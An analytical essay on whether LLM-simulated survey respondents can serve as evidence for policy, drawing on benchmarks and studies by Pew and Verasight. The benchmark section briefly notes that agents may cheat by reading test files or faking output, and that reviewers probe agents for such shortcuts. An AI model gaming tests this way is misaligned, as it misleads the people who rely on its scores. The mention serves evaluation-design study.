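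*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) shows how raw accuracy can overstate a model's skill. The study gave 27 models the profiles of 1,511 Serbian adults and compared the models' predictions with the adults' actual reactions to 56 social media posts. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, the models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most frequent responses would have been right about 79.3% of the time. A second test allowed only "like" and "dislike" and averaged the success rates on the two, so always answering "like" would score 50%. The best models scored about 65.5%, so they had some skill, but much less than 70.7% suggests.

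### Validating first or simulating first

Even when a model has forecast known results well, its user still has to justify relying on it for a question whose answer is unknown. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of using simulations. In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers show that a model matches people in some cases and then use it without people in related ones. For example, one team found that models reproduced human patterns in trust games and concluded that the models could be used to study human trust more broadly. In *simulate-then-validate*, researchers use the model for pretesting, to help them choose a study that they then run with people.

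For the congestion charge, validating first might mean checking that the model reproduces real surveys about bus fares and parking before asking it about the $9 charge. Simulating first might mean trying twelve messages on simulated renters, then testing the best two on real renters. Only the second plan collects real people's answers to the question the council will vote on.

Hullman and colleagues argue that success on the first set of questions can't rule out systematic error on the next, even under optimistic conditions. They consider validate-then-simulate useful for much exploratory work but unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. In a test by Cui and colleagues, simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people, depending on the model. They also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not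 been significant in people.

Suppose the city has 100 candidate messages, of which 20 would change renters' minds. At those rates, the simulation flags about 16 of the 20 good messages and 66 of the 80 useless ones. About one in five of the flagged messages then works, the same proportion as in the original 100. This is the worst case, and some of the "useless" effects in the original studies may have been real but too small to detect. Researchers can also manufacture significance in a simulation as easily as a small margin of error. The results from Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the city would do better to rank the messages by simulated effect and test those at the top.

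Even a model that gets the overall figure right can mislead. *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the same research, warns that a model's errors may be related to the traits a researcher cares about. Suppose half the city's renters own a car, and that 50% of the car owners and 74% of the others favour the charge, which makes 62% overall. A model that puts both groups at 62% passes any check on the total but misses the 24-point difference between them. The council would wrongly conclude that car ownership makes no difference to renters' views on a charge for driving.

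For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues favour a third approach, *statistical calibration*, which uses a sample of human answers to correct the simulated ones. If the city can afford to question only a few hundred renters, it should ask them about the charge itself, after the simulation, rather than checking the model against an older question about parking.

### Three ways to reach the same result

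The abstract of the ICML position paper names three mechanisms that could produce a simulated result. In *training-prior retrieval*, the model recalls patterns from the text it was trained on. In *prompt-induced role compliance*, it plays the role the prompt assigns. In *interactional emergence*, the result arises because the agents respond to one another. Different combinations of the three can yield the same results, which makes them *observationally equivalent*, so a good match with human data can't show which mechanisms produced the result. The paper calls for an *identification strategy*, meaning assumptions and tests that single out one explanation from the several that fit the data.

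An invented example shows why this matters for policy. A city requires households to put glass in a separate box on the kerb, and in a simulation of 1,000 households 60% comply. The model may have read about many such schemes and be repeating a typical rate. Or 600 of the personas may include a line such as "cares about the environment", in which case those agents comply because their prompts imply that they should. Or the agents may be watching each other's boxes, with a chance of complying given by

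chance of complying = 0.30 + 0.50 × (share of neighbours who comply)

With 60% of the neighbours complying, this comes to 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60, so compliance stays at 60%.

Now the city replaces the boxes with closed bins in the basement, and nobody can see what the neighbours do. The second term disappears.

| What produces the answers | Compliance with boxes on the kerb | Compliance with bins in the basement |
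|---|---|---|
| Recall of training text | 60% | 60% |
| Obedience to the prompted role | 60% | 60% |
| Interaction between agents | 60% | 30% |

Suppose a survey had found that 60% of real households complied with the old scheme. All three versions of the simulation would have matched that result, yet their predictions for the new scheme differ by 30 points. So even forecasters, who don't need to explain an outcome, sometimes need the right mechanism. They can ignore it as long as conditions stay much the same, but a policy that changes those conditions may change the outcome in a way that only a simulation with the right mechanism would predict.

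Hiding the boxes separates interaction from recall and obedience, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. For that, the researchers could delete the line about the environment from the personas and see whether compliance falls. Mixtures are harder to identify. If compliance drops to 45% when the boxes are hidden, half the agents may be following the formula above while the rest ignore their neighbours, or all of them may be following a weaker version, 0.45 + 0.25 × (share of neighbours who comply), which also gives 60% with the boxes visible and 45% with them hidden. The researchers would have to look at how individual agents respond to tell these apart.

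The test works only if hiding the boxes changes nothing else. If the new prompt announces that neighbours can no longer see each other's recycling, the model may apply the general idea that people behave worse when unobserved, and report lower compliance without any interaction between agents. Rewording the prompt can also change whom the model is imitating, a problem called user drift. It would be safer to keep the wording constant, give the agents made-up figures for their neighbours' compliance, and check whether their behaviour follows the figures, which would show that they are at least responding to them.

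*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) measures the effect of an intervention that corresponds to each candidate mechanism, then tests whether the effect holds with other models and wordings. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) instead proposes looking inside the model, on the grounds that researchers can't isolate a cause when different internal processes produce the same behaviour. Both methods could establish how a simulation works, but not whether people on a real street would recycle less if their bins were hidden.

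*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that developers mostly check whether agents stay in character and hold plausible conversations. Agents that merely obey their prompts would do very well on both checks. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* finds no consensus on how to validate multi-agent simulations.

The result from Hewitt and colleagues fits this argument, and the position paper's abstract concedes it. GPT-4 reached r = 0.85 using simulated participants who answered survey questions without talking to one another. It could not have recalled the results of studies from after its training cutoff, but it could have recalled more general patterns, such as which kinds of message tend to persuade Americans, and may have relied mostly on these. That is respectable for a forecast, since human experts also rely on what they have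 read.

### When the model knows the game

Recall is a particular problem in multi-agent simulations, because many of them set out to reproduce a famous result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, examined a *Science Advances* study in which Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired language-model agents at random in a "naming game". In each round both agents picked a word from a list, and each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. After enough rounds the whole population settled on one word. Ashery and colleagues interpreted this as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

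Barrie and Törnberg object that the simulation's own code cut an agent's list down to the matching word after each success, which made further matches on that word more likely whatever the model did. They also object that the models may have already learned how such games end. To test this, they gave 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any social science theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would turn out for the whole group. GPT-4.1 coded the replies, and the researchers checked its coding by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and correctly gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge on one choice, though many did predict it.

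This shows only that recall could explain the result. The question about existing theories gives the model a strong hint, and a model that can name a theory when asked may not be using it when it plays. The prompt also states the rewards, so anyone who can reason will see that repeating a success is sensible, whether or not they have read about coordination games. But Barrie and Törnberg's main claim is only that genuine self-organisation and repetition of the literature would look the same from outside, and the test makes a good case for that.

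This problem is also hard to fix. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because the model would still recognise its structure. Researchers could invent a game that is not in the model's training data, but they would then need a human study to learn how people play it, and simulation is largely meant to avoid human studies. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people can have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

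The same doubt applies to other reported successes. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* reports that its simulation faithfully reproduces classical cultural dynamics, and attributes the patterns to interaction between agents. But classical dynamics are the ones most likely to appear in a model's training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical audit of such simulations, concludes that many "emergent" behaviours are products of the method. In the recycling example, even a drop from 60% to 30% could come from agents reproducing a result from their training data, since researchers have long studied how neighbours influence each other.

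### Whether this defeats simulation as a method

Anthis and colleagues make the most careful case for the other side. Their long-term aim is clearly to substitute simulated data for human data, since they define a simulation as producing data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. They list five obstacles: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy, "alienness" and poor generalisation to new settings. Alienness means that a model matches human behaviour on the surface but produces it by a process unlike ours. This is close to the identification problem. They treat alienness as a fundamental challenge, but one that researchers can overcome.

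One example shows how far off the reviewed models could be. In this game, players choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. People choose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, but the language models almost always chose 19 or 20. A policy that depends on people trying to outguess one another would therefore look quite different in a simulated market of such agents than in practice.

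Anthis and colleagues expect this to improve. They suggest that models and human minds may converge because both have to represent the same world accurately, and they point to Centaur, a model that another team trained further on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's internal activity predicts human brain scans more consistently than its base model's does. This evidence is interesting but indirect, because a model can share some structure with human brains and still reach its answer to a question about road charges differently from people. Anthis told Miller in a 2025 interview that one more year of concerted work could bring substantial improvements. In September 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported on a new study in which digital twins still failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

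The two sides barely disagree about present uses. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. The position paper allows simulations to be used for hypotheses and forecasts. The two sides disagree about complete studies without human participants, which Anthis and colleagues hope to see eventually, even for large government policies.

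A defender of simulation could call the identification standard unfair, because human experiments often leave the mechanism unknown too. Researchers don't need to fully explain a result before acting on it, but a human experiment has a connection to the population that a simulation lacks. If a randomised experiment shows that the sentence about buses raises support among renters, the city can use the sentence without knowing why it works, because the people in the experiment are renters and whatever process produced the effect exists in renters. Outside the range of questions on which somebody has checked a simulation, the only reason to believe its answer is that the model's process would respond to the new situation as people would, and a good fit on the old questions doesn't establish that.

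The argument therefore limits what simulations can be claimed to show, but doesn't defeat the method. If researchers want to know which version of a short message will do better with American adults, and the message is very like those in the 70 experiments, the forecasting record is a decent guide and the mechanism hardly matters. The record is of very little use for predicting the effects of a policy that changes how people see and influence one another. A better model than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may well forecast more accurately, but more successes on the familiar kind of question won't show that it can predict the effects of such a policy. As a useful next step, Anthis and colleagues propose that researchers publish simulated predictions alongside expert forecasts before they collect the human data. If some of those studies changed the conditions under which people interact, they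 would begin to test the claim now in doubt.

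## Why agent benchmarks pass a pipeline that fails as evidence

A city that accepts these limits and chooses the pipeline with the best scores on public benchmarks can still get a brief that misleads the council, even if that pipeline got full marks. These *agent benchmarks* are standard sets of tasks on which developers score agents, usually by whether the final result is correct.

### How the scoring works

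Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a widely used design. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a computing environment and a test script. The agent reads the instruction and types commands in the environment, and then the script checks the result. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation for running an earlier version, the agent has one attempt and passes only if every test in the script succeeds. The overall score is the share of tasks passed, averaged over repeated runs. The tests check what the agent leaves behind, which Terminal-Bench's *Task Overview* calls the final state of the terminal.

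Terminal-Bench's first release of 80 tasks included data analysis and scientific workflows as well as programming, and later versions added more non-coding tasks. The current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, adjusts the time and memory that agents get, repairs faulty tasks and removes those that had become too easy. These changes make the scores less noisy, but they don't address where an agent's data came from.

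*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. The scorer compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that annotators specified beforehand. The current version, Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks across airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. Using a simulated customer is reasonable for checking whether an agent changed the right booking, since the annotators have already decided what the right booking is.

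FIRE-Bench rewards a research agent for rediscovering published findings, so here too the right answer is known before the agent starts.

Benchmark developers have good reason to check results rather than methods, because a programming problem usually has many valid solutions. They also worry that an agent may cheat by reading the test files or faking the output. The data company Snorkel AI describes a review process that prompts agents to cheat before reviewers approve a task. When an agent finds a shortcut, the reviewers often rewrite the test to check the final state instead of the method.

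### Full marks for the congestion-charge pipeline

Suppose a developer turns the official's request into a task of this kind and writes five tests. The respondent file must have 1,000 rows that match the census. The answer file must contain 1,000 complete questionnaires. The analysis code must run, the percentage in the report must match the code's output, and the policy brief must fit on a page and answer the official's question. The pipeline passes all five tests and would pass them on every repeat, as would several other ways of producing the same files.

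| Source of the 1,000 questionnaires | Headline of the brief | Tests passed | Does the evidence support the headline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters picked at random | "62% of renters back the charge" | 5 of 5 | Yes, give or take 3 points |
| A language model | "62% of simulated renters back the charge" | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| A language model | "62% of renters back the charge" | 5 of 5 | No |
| A random-number generator set to answer yes 62% of the time | "62% of renters back the charge" | 5 of 5 | No |

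None of the tests checks whether real people answered the survey, or whether this is disclosed in the brief. More tests of the same files wouldn't show whether real people answered, because the same 1,000 rows could have come from any of the three sources. In software, how an agent produced a result rarely matters. If a web server works, the user has what she wanted. It matters for a survey because the value of the result depends on how it was obtained.

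Scoring the pipeline against a goal state wouldn't help either. The annotators would have to know the true share of renters in favour, and if they did, the city wouldn't need the pipeline. They could use an old survey question with a published answer, but then a pipeline that guessed the answer would score as well as one that measured it.

### Benchmarks that compare simulated people with real ones

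Some newer benchmarks do contain answers from real people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries and asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. The score is

100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from an even split to people)

where distance means the share of answers that would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split across the options scores 0. If 62% of real renters back the charge and a model predicts 80%, the model is 18 points off while an even split is only 12 points off. The model's score is 100 × (1 − 18/12) = −50, so the city would have done better to assume that renters were split down the middle. (In practice the benchmark divides by an average over each dataset, which avoids dividing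 by zero when people really are evenly split.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so newer ones may well do better. Letting models reason for longer didn't help, however. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. People are often divided on the policy questions that need a survey.

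A good score on this benchmark is still weak evidence about how well a silicon sample works. Hu and colleagues had the tuned models state the percentages directly, as in "Option A: 30%", because this gave better predictions. A silicon sample instead combines the answers of 1,000 separate personas, and a model can describe a distribution without being able to sample from it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) sets out to measure a further problem with scoring individual answers. A renter might say yes to the charge on 60% of occasions and no on 40%, and happen to say no when surveyed. An accuracy test would mark a model wrong for reproducing those probabilities exactly, because its most likely answer is "yes", but would give full marks to a model that put the probability of "no" at 100%.

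The SubjSim benchmark therefore asks people for more than one answer. For each of 100 questions, 193 people distributed "probability balls" among the options to show how likely they were to choose each. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model put 57% of its probability on the wrong options on average, by the same measure of distance. Ordinary training on single answers cut that to 40%, and a method that pools the answers of similar people cut it to 27%. SubjSim can thus expose simulated people whose answers are much too certain. But the balls record what people believe they would choose, which may differ from what they would say if asked repeatedly.

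Unlike these two benchmarks, *HumanStudy-Bench* runs experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies, including ones on framing, bargaining and first impressions, and had agents take part in them trial by trial. They tested ten models under four designs, from no persona to a persona with a detailed life story. Each simulation had as many agents as the original study had participants, so nobody could make a result statistically significant just by adding agents.

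One of the two scores measures whether agents and people support the same conclusion about an effect. If the human data make it 95% likely that the effect exists, and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the score is

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23

The best combination of model and design reached 0.53 out of 1 on the first score, and the average was about 0.40. On the other score, which compares effect sizes, the best agents got 0.265, whereas an ideal repeat of the studies with new people would get about 0.93. Adding demographic details improved the first score for nine of the ten models, but also adding a life story did not reliably improve it further.

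The agents were worst at telling large effects from small ones. No combination's effect sizes correlated with the human ones above 0.31, far below the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found for GPT-4. The two results are compatible, because Hewitt and colleagues used survey experiments, many of them more alike in format than a bargaining game and a test of first impressions. Most of the models in HumanStudy-Bench are also small or cheap versions. The models mostly recognised these famous experiments and still failed to reproduce them, so unfamiliarity with the studies doesn't explain the poor scores.

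The fourth benchmark, SILICA, covers interaction. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 openly available models through five games, for a total of 9,115 runs. In one game, four players repeatedly choose how many of their 20 points to put into a common pot that benefits everybody. People typically start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data came acceptably close to the human figure. By the tenth round none did, and seven of them were giving more than at the start. Letting players pay to punish one another raised contributions in the human experiment, but contributions fell in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible.

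Bin Tareaf also changed details that should make no difference. In a game about cooperation, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Another test changed the rules of the *ultimatum game* in a way that should affect decisions. In this game, one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, rejection gives the responder 40 points, so the responder gains by refusing anything less. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold at 40. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits how people play the ordinary game better than it fits the new rules.

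This exposes agents that repeat a known result when the situation has changed. It can't show that an agent behaves like a person, because the standard in the altered game is the most profitable choice, which people often don't make. SILICA's models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the scores don't measure how well the strongest current models would do.

### All four need human data

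Each of these benchmarks uses data from people whom researchers have already studied. The 12 experiments in HumanStudy-Bench date from 1946 to 2007. Most of SILICA's human figures come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. In SubjSim, even the training method that succeeded used answers from about 165 people to the same 100 questions that the test participants answered. A city that collected that many renters' answers about the $9 charge to train a simulation would already have a small survey.

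Officials mostly turn to a simulation because they have no human answers to their question, so they can only check the model on a related one. Hullman and colleagues warn that such a check can't rule out systematic error on the new question. For example, the city could raise the charge from $5 to $15 in the prompt and confirm that support falls. But a model that puts support at 80% for the $5 charge and one that puts it at 45% could both pass, and the council's decision may depend on which is right.

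### Whether the failure is really invisible

The ICML position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* claims that simulated answers reach policy decisions through a failure "invisible to standard agent benchmarks". This is true of the tests usually included in benchmarks that score the final state, and the congestion-charge pipeline passes because nobody wrote a test that it could fail.

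Benchmarks can detect this failure if they include a test for it. A Terminal-Bench test is ordinary code, so a developer could add a sixth test that fails any brief that presents simulated renters as real ones. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the pipeline's score on that task would then drop from full marks to zero. Researchers are also looking for such tests. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, an ICML workshop description, asks for diagnostics "beyond terminal success", based on records of what agents did along the way.

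The benchmarks with human data can also detect part of the problem. If a city learned that its model scored below zero on transport questions, it would have good reason to distrust the 62%. SILICA partly separates recall from a response to the situation, which the position paper describes as the central difficulty. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* goes further in one respect, by checking whether the agents' recorded actions happened in the order a proposed mechanism requires.

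SILICA also provides the best evidence for the position paper's worry. In its version of the naming game, six models agreed on a word as early as the scoring rule could detect. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were recalling the outcome rather than negotiating. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, most models still reached agreement but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the records showed some negotiation. SILICA was designed to catch false explanations, but its original set of variations had no test that would catch this one. Bin Tareaf added the shuffled lists only after reading transcripts.

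### Test items that would catch it

*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* calls for shared benchmarks built around specific problems. Adding three kinds of test item would make these benchmarks much more useful for judging a policy pipeline.

One such item is a question that people answer only after the model's training cutoff. Studies published after that date are a start, but a pipeline with a search tool can look them up, so it is safer to record the pipeline's forecast before anybody surveys the renters. The scorer should allow for the survey's margin of error, so that a pipeline doesn't lose marks for missing by 2 points when the survey is only accurate to within 3. It should also compare the forecast with a simple guess, such as the result in the last city that asked. These items are expensive because they have to be replaced once the survey is public, since the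 next model may train on it.

HumanStudy-Bench includes only strong effects that other researchers have replicated, so it doesn't penalize an agent that also reacts to treatments that don't change people's answers. Its scoring formula could handle such treatments. If the human data make an effect only 5% likely and the simulation makes it 90% likely, the score is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14. But treatments that truly do nothing are hard to identify, because a small study can miss a real effect.

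Suppose the treatment is a sentence about the colour of the toll cameras, and support differs by 0.3 points between two groups of 5,000 real renters. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.9 points. If the developers decided beforehand that effects within 2 points in either direction are negligible, they can use the sentence as a treatment with no meaningful effect. They should include treatments that work as well, or a model that always predicts no effect will score very well.

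The third kind tests whether the agent presents simulated answers as renters' views. The agent gets the official's request, the census tables and a language model, but no way to reach renters. To pass, it must either label the 62% as simulated wherever the figure appears, or decline to state what renters think and recommend a survey. Developers can score this without human answers because they know nobody was asked. It is therefore the only one of the three that works where no such answers exist, which is where a city is most tempted to simulate them.

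Searching the brief for the word "simulated" would be too weak a test, because Heartland Forward's sheet says at the end that Aaru simulates individuals. A better test is to give the page to someone who hasn't seen the files and ask how many real people answered the questions. The pipeline fails if the reader says 1,000.

An agent could still pass by attaching a warning to everything, so each task needs a second version in which the folder also contains a sound survey of 1,000 real renters. The right response to that version is to report the survey's result plainly, with the margin of error. With 50 such pairs, an agent that always adds a warning would get 50 of the 100 tasks right but never both tasks in a pair, so the benchmark should give credit only when both are right.

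The grading could also be finer than pass or fail. SILICA grades claims rather than models, on three levels. An *exploratory* claim holds in at least one model under the standard set-up. A *robust* claim also holds when the set-up is changed in at least three model families, and altered payoffs don't reverse it. A *transferable* claim must also match the human figures and show signs of the same mechanism. In Bin Tareaf's results, where the researcher assigned the grades, no finding was transferable and only the formation of shared conventions was robust. In a test of pipelines, the agent would have to grade its own findings, and it would lose marks for grading the 62% any higher than exploratory.

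## Checking simulated answers against real ones

The city can find out how far to trust its 62% by asking some real renters the same question. A few hundred are often enough to expose a bad simulation, if the city decides beforehand what to compare and how large an error it can accept.

### Setting up the comparison

The comparison should cover the quantities that the decision depends on. The council wants to know whether most renters support the $9 charge, so it needs the overall share. If it is considering a discount for car owners, it also needs the gap between renters with and without a car. If it fears protests, it needs the share who are strongly opposed, and if it is planning an information campaign, it needs the share who aren't sure. A 5-point error in overall support is harmless if simulated support is 75%, but could reverse the decision if simulated support is 53%. The city should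 write down how much error it will accept in each quantity before it sees any human answers, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever error it finds.

Real renters then answer the same items, with the same wording, order and answer options, at about the same time. If the people can choose "not sure" and the personas can't, the comparison mixes the model's error with the effect of different answer options. The simulated answers must be final before the human ones arrive. Otherwise somebody can adjust the prompts until the two agree, and that agreement is little evidence that the personas would match people on a new question.

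Pew Research Center's study of digital twins followed most of this procedure. Its main results come from comparing twins run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with their human counterparts on three surveys from January (6,700 panellists), March (3,398) and April 2026 (4,981). Each twin got the same version of the questionnaire as its panellist, in Spanish if the panellist had answered in Spanish, and Pew applied survey weights to the twins as it would to people. For the March and April surveys, the simulation began the day after the real survey closed. Pew had used the January survey to test different set-ups, which if anything should have helped the twins on that survey.

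### How far off the averages were

Across the three surveys, the twins' percentages were off by an average of 12 points. The error was just as large on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, so a long public record of answers didn't help. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives the example of Donald Trump's approval rating, which fell from 37% in January to 34% in April among real adults. Among the twins, it was 46% both times, so a campaign that tracked opinion with them would have missed the drop.

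Switching models doesn't solve this. On the January survey, Pew Research Center measured an average error of 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but the two models did well on almost entirely different questions, and neither was reliably better on any topic. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each came within 5 points. Both came that close on whether people have a retirement account, but only GPT-5.1 did on whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, and only Opus did on satisfaction with the way things are going. Researchers could not have identified these questions without the human answers.

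*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments at the polling company Verasight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the report includes its prompts and the error on each question in the final experiment.

The first experiment gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents. The model's estimate of Trump's approval was off by about 4 points, but its estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents were off by roughly 15. On a question about loosening zoning rules to build more homes, the closest of these to the city's question, the model put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. The second experiment added voting records, an opinion about tariffs and a newer model. These changes improved some answers and worsened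 others. The third experiment covered 52 mostly non-political questions and had an average error of 14.5 points.

For the fourth, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best pipeline they could, called THESEUS. It drew 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every answer option instead of choosing one. The average error over 16 questions fell to 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the congressional elections, but 12.8 on how much they had heard about a recent US strike in Venezuela. Raising the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The pipeline also costs more than it appears to, because the 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 by Verasight's estimate.

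To judge whether an error is large, Verasight repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from its real data and measured how much their results differed from the full results. THESEUS's error came close to this "sampling floor" on presidential approval and the congressional vote, which are also the questions for which anyone can look up a recent human poll.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November, compares forecasts for 14 Senate races with preliminary results. The forecasts were fixed five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have seen the outcomes. The typical miss on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for polling averages from the day the forecasts were fixed. The simulation called nine winners correctly and the polls ten. I read this as a narrower defeat than the report's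 flat "No" suggests, because 14 races are few and the polls did badly too. But elections suit the method unusually well, because Verasight could calibrate its personas to the 2024 results. The city has no earlier vote on a congestion charge to calibrate to.

### "Not sure" and knowing too much

Simulated respondents tend to understate how many people have no opinion on a policy. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", 16% of Pew Research Center's panellists chose it, compared with 4% of the simulated twins, even though Pew had told the twins that it was realistic not to know about some topics.

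A pipeline can match the human share of "don't know" answers because its prompt supplies the figure. The THESEUS prompt instructs the model to give "don't know" a probability of 2–5% on familiar questions and 18–35% on obscure ones. If the simulated share then matches the human one, the match may show only that the model followed the instruction. A check should therefore include reading the prompt for numbers that the simulation is supposed to produce without being given them.

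The twins also got too many factual questions right. On 13 questions about subjects such as NATO and the US Constitution, people were right about half the time and the twins about 80% of the time. For example, 52% of people picked freedom of the press as a First Amendment right, compared with 98% of twins. When a twin didn't give the correct answer, it almost always chose "not sure", whereas real people often believe something false. If a city used twins to find out whether renters had heard that low-income drivers would be exempt from the charge, the results could easily suggest that nearly all of them had, and the city would cancel a leaflet that many renters needed.

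### Missing disagreement

A simulation can get the balance of opinion right and still misrepresent how people disagree. Pew's January survey asked whether abortion should be legal.

| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Legal in all or most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | 60% |
| Twins on Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 62% |
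| Twins on GPT-5.1 | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% | 48% |

A check that compared only the last column would pass Opus, which is 2 points off. Yet 21% of its twins would have to change their answers to match the human percentages. With the four answers numbered from 1 to 4, the averages are almost identical, at 2.27 for people and 2.24 for the twins. But the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.89 for people and about half that, 0.45, for the twins. None of the twins chose the answer that abortion should be illegal in all cases.

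On 47% of the questions, Pew Research Center found at least one answer option that no twin chose, which never happened with people. The twins also gave too few of the less common answers about personal experience. One in five adults has trouble falling asleep on most days or every day, but only 1% of twins reported this. A health department that used the twins to estimate demand for a sleep clinic would find almost none.

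*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* calls a model that answers this way an "average persona". In its example, a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose the less popular ones much less often than people did. Verasight cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated answers varied far less than those of real participants in a long-running US election survey. They also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

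### Groups that are too far apart or too close together

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the overview of Pew's project, reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Some of Pew's twins resembled caricatures of their party. Among Republicans, 93% of twins approved of US strikes on Iran, compared with 67% of real people. Among Democrats, 94% of twins thought the conflict would leave the Iranian people worse off, compared with 56% of real people. On the second question, the gap between the parties was 39 points in reality and 81 in the simulation. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), another part of the project, describes exaggerated differences between groups as a general tendency.

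The way a pipeline collects answers could produce this by itself. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a Republican with a certain profile approves of the strikes. If every twin with that profile gives its most likely answer, 100% of them approve. Recording the probability instead would give the group an approval rate of 70%.

THESEUS, which recorded probabilities, erred in the opposite direction. Its simulated Republicans weren't conservative enough and its simulated Democrats weren't liberal enough, so both groups' answers were too close to an even split. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, about twice the overall error of 6.6, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the groups are combined. Verasight also found in the Senate test that the simulation mostly got the direction of demographic divides right but made them too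 small.

The two pipelines differ in other ways, so the method of collecting answers may not be the whole explanation. But a correction that shrinks every gap between groups would improve Pew's results and make Verasight's worse, so the city has to check the groups in its own pipeline.

Simulated answers can get even the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction right 84.3% of the time. The test used kinds of surveys that the system had seen in training, and a simulated answer that showed no difference between groups counted as half right. I would expect a lower figure on an unfamiliar local question.

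### Why a match on the overall percentage is weak evidence

A *marginal* is an overall figure, such as the share of all respondents who say yes, that doesn't show who gave which answer. Simulated answers can match a marginal for many reasons, and *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Nakajima had GPT-4.1 play four versions of a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other, using 16 one-sentence personas. Before collecting these data, Nakajima registered a broad target range of 36% to 63% for average cooperation in the first round. Three versions fell within that range, and the fourth missed it by 1.1 points.

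Those averages combined two groups of personas. Eight had mostly cooperative traits, such as being agreeable and patient, and eight had mostly the opposite traits. In one version the cooperative personas cooperated 86.5% of the time and the others 14.6%, which averages to 50.5%, well inside the range. With twelve cooperative personas and four others behaving the same way, the average would have been about 69% and the simulation would have failed. So it passed partly because Nakajima had written equal numbers of each.

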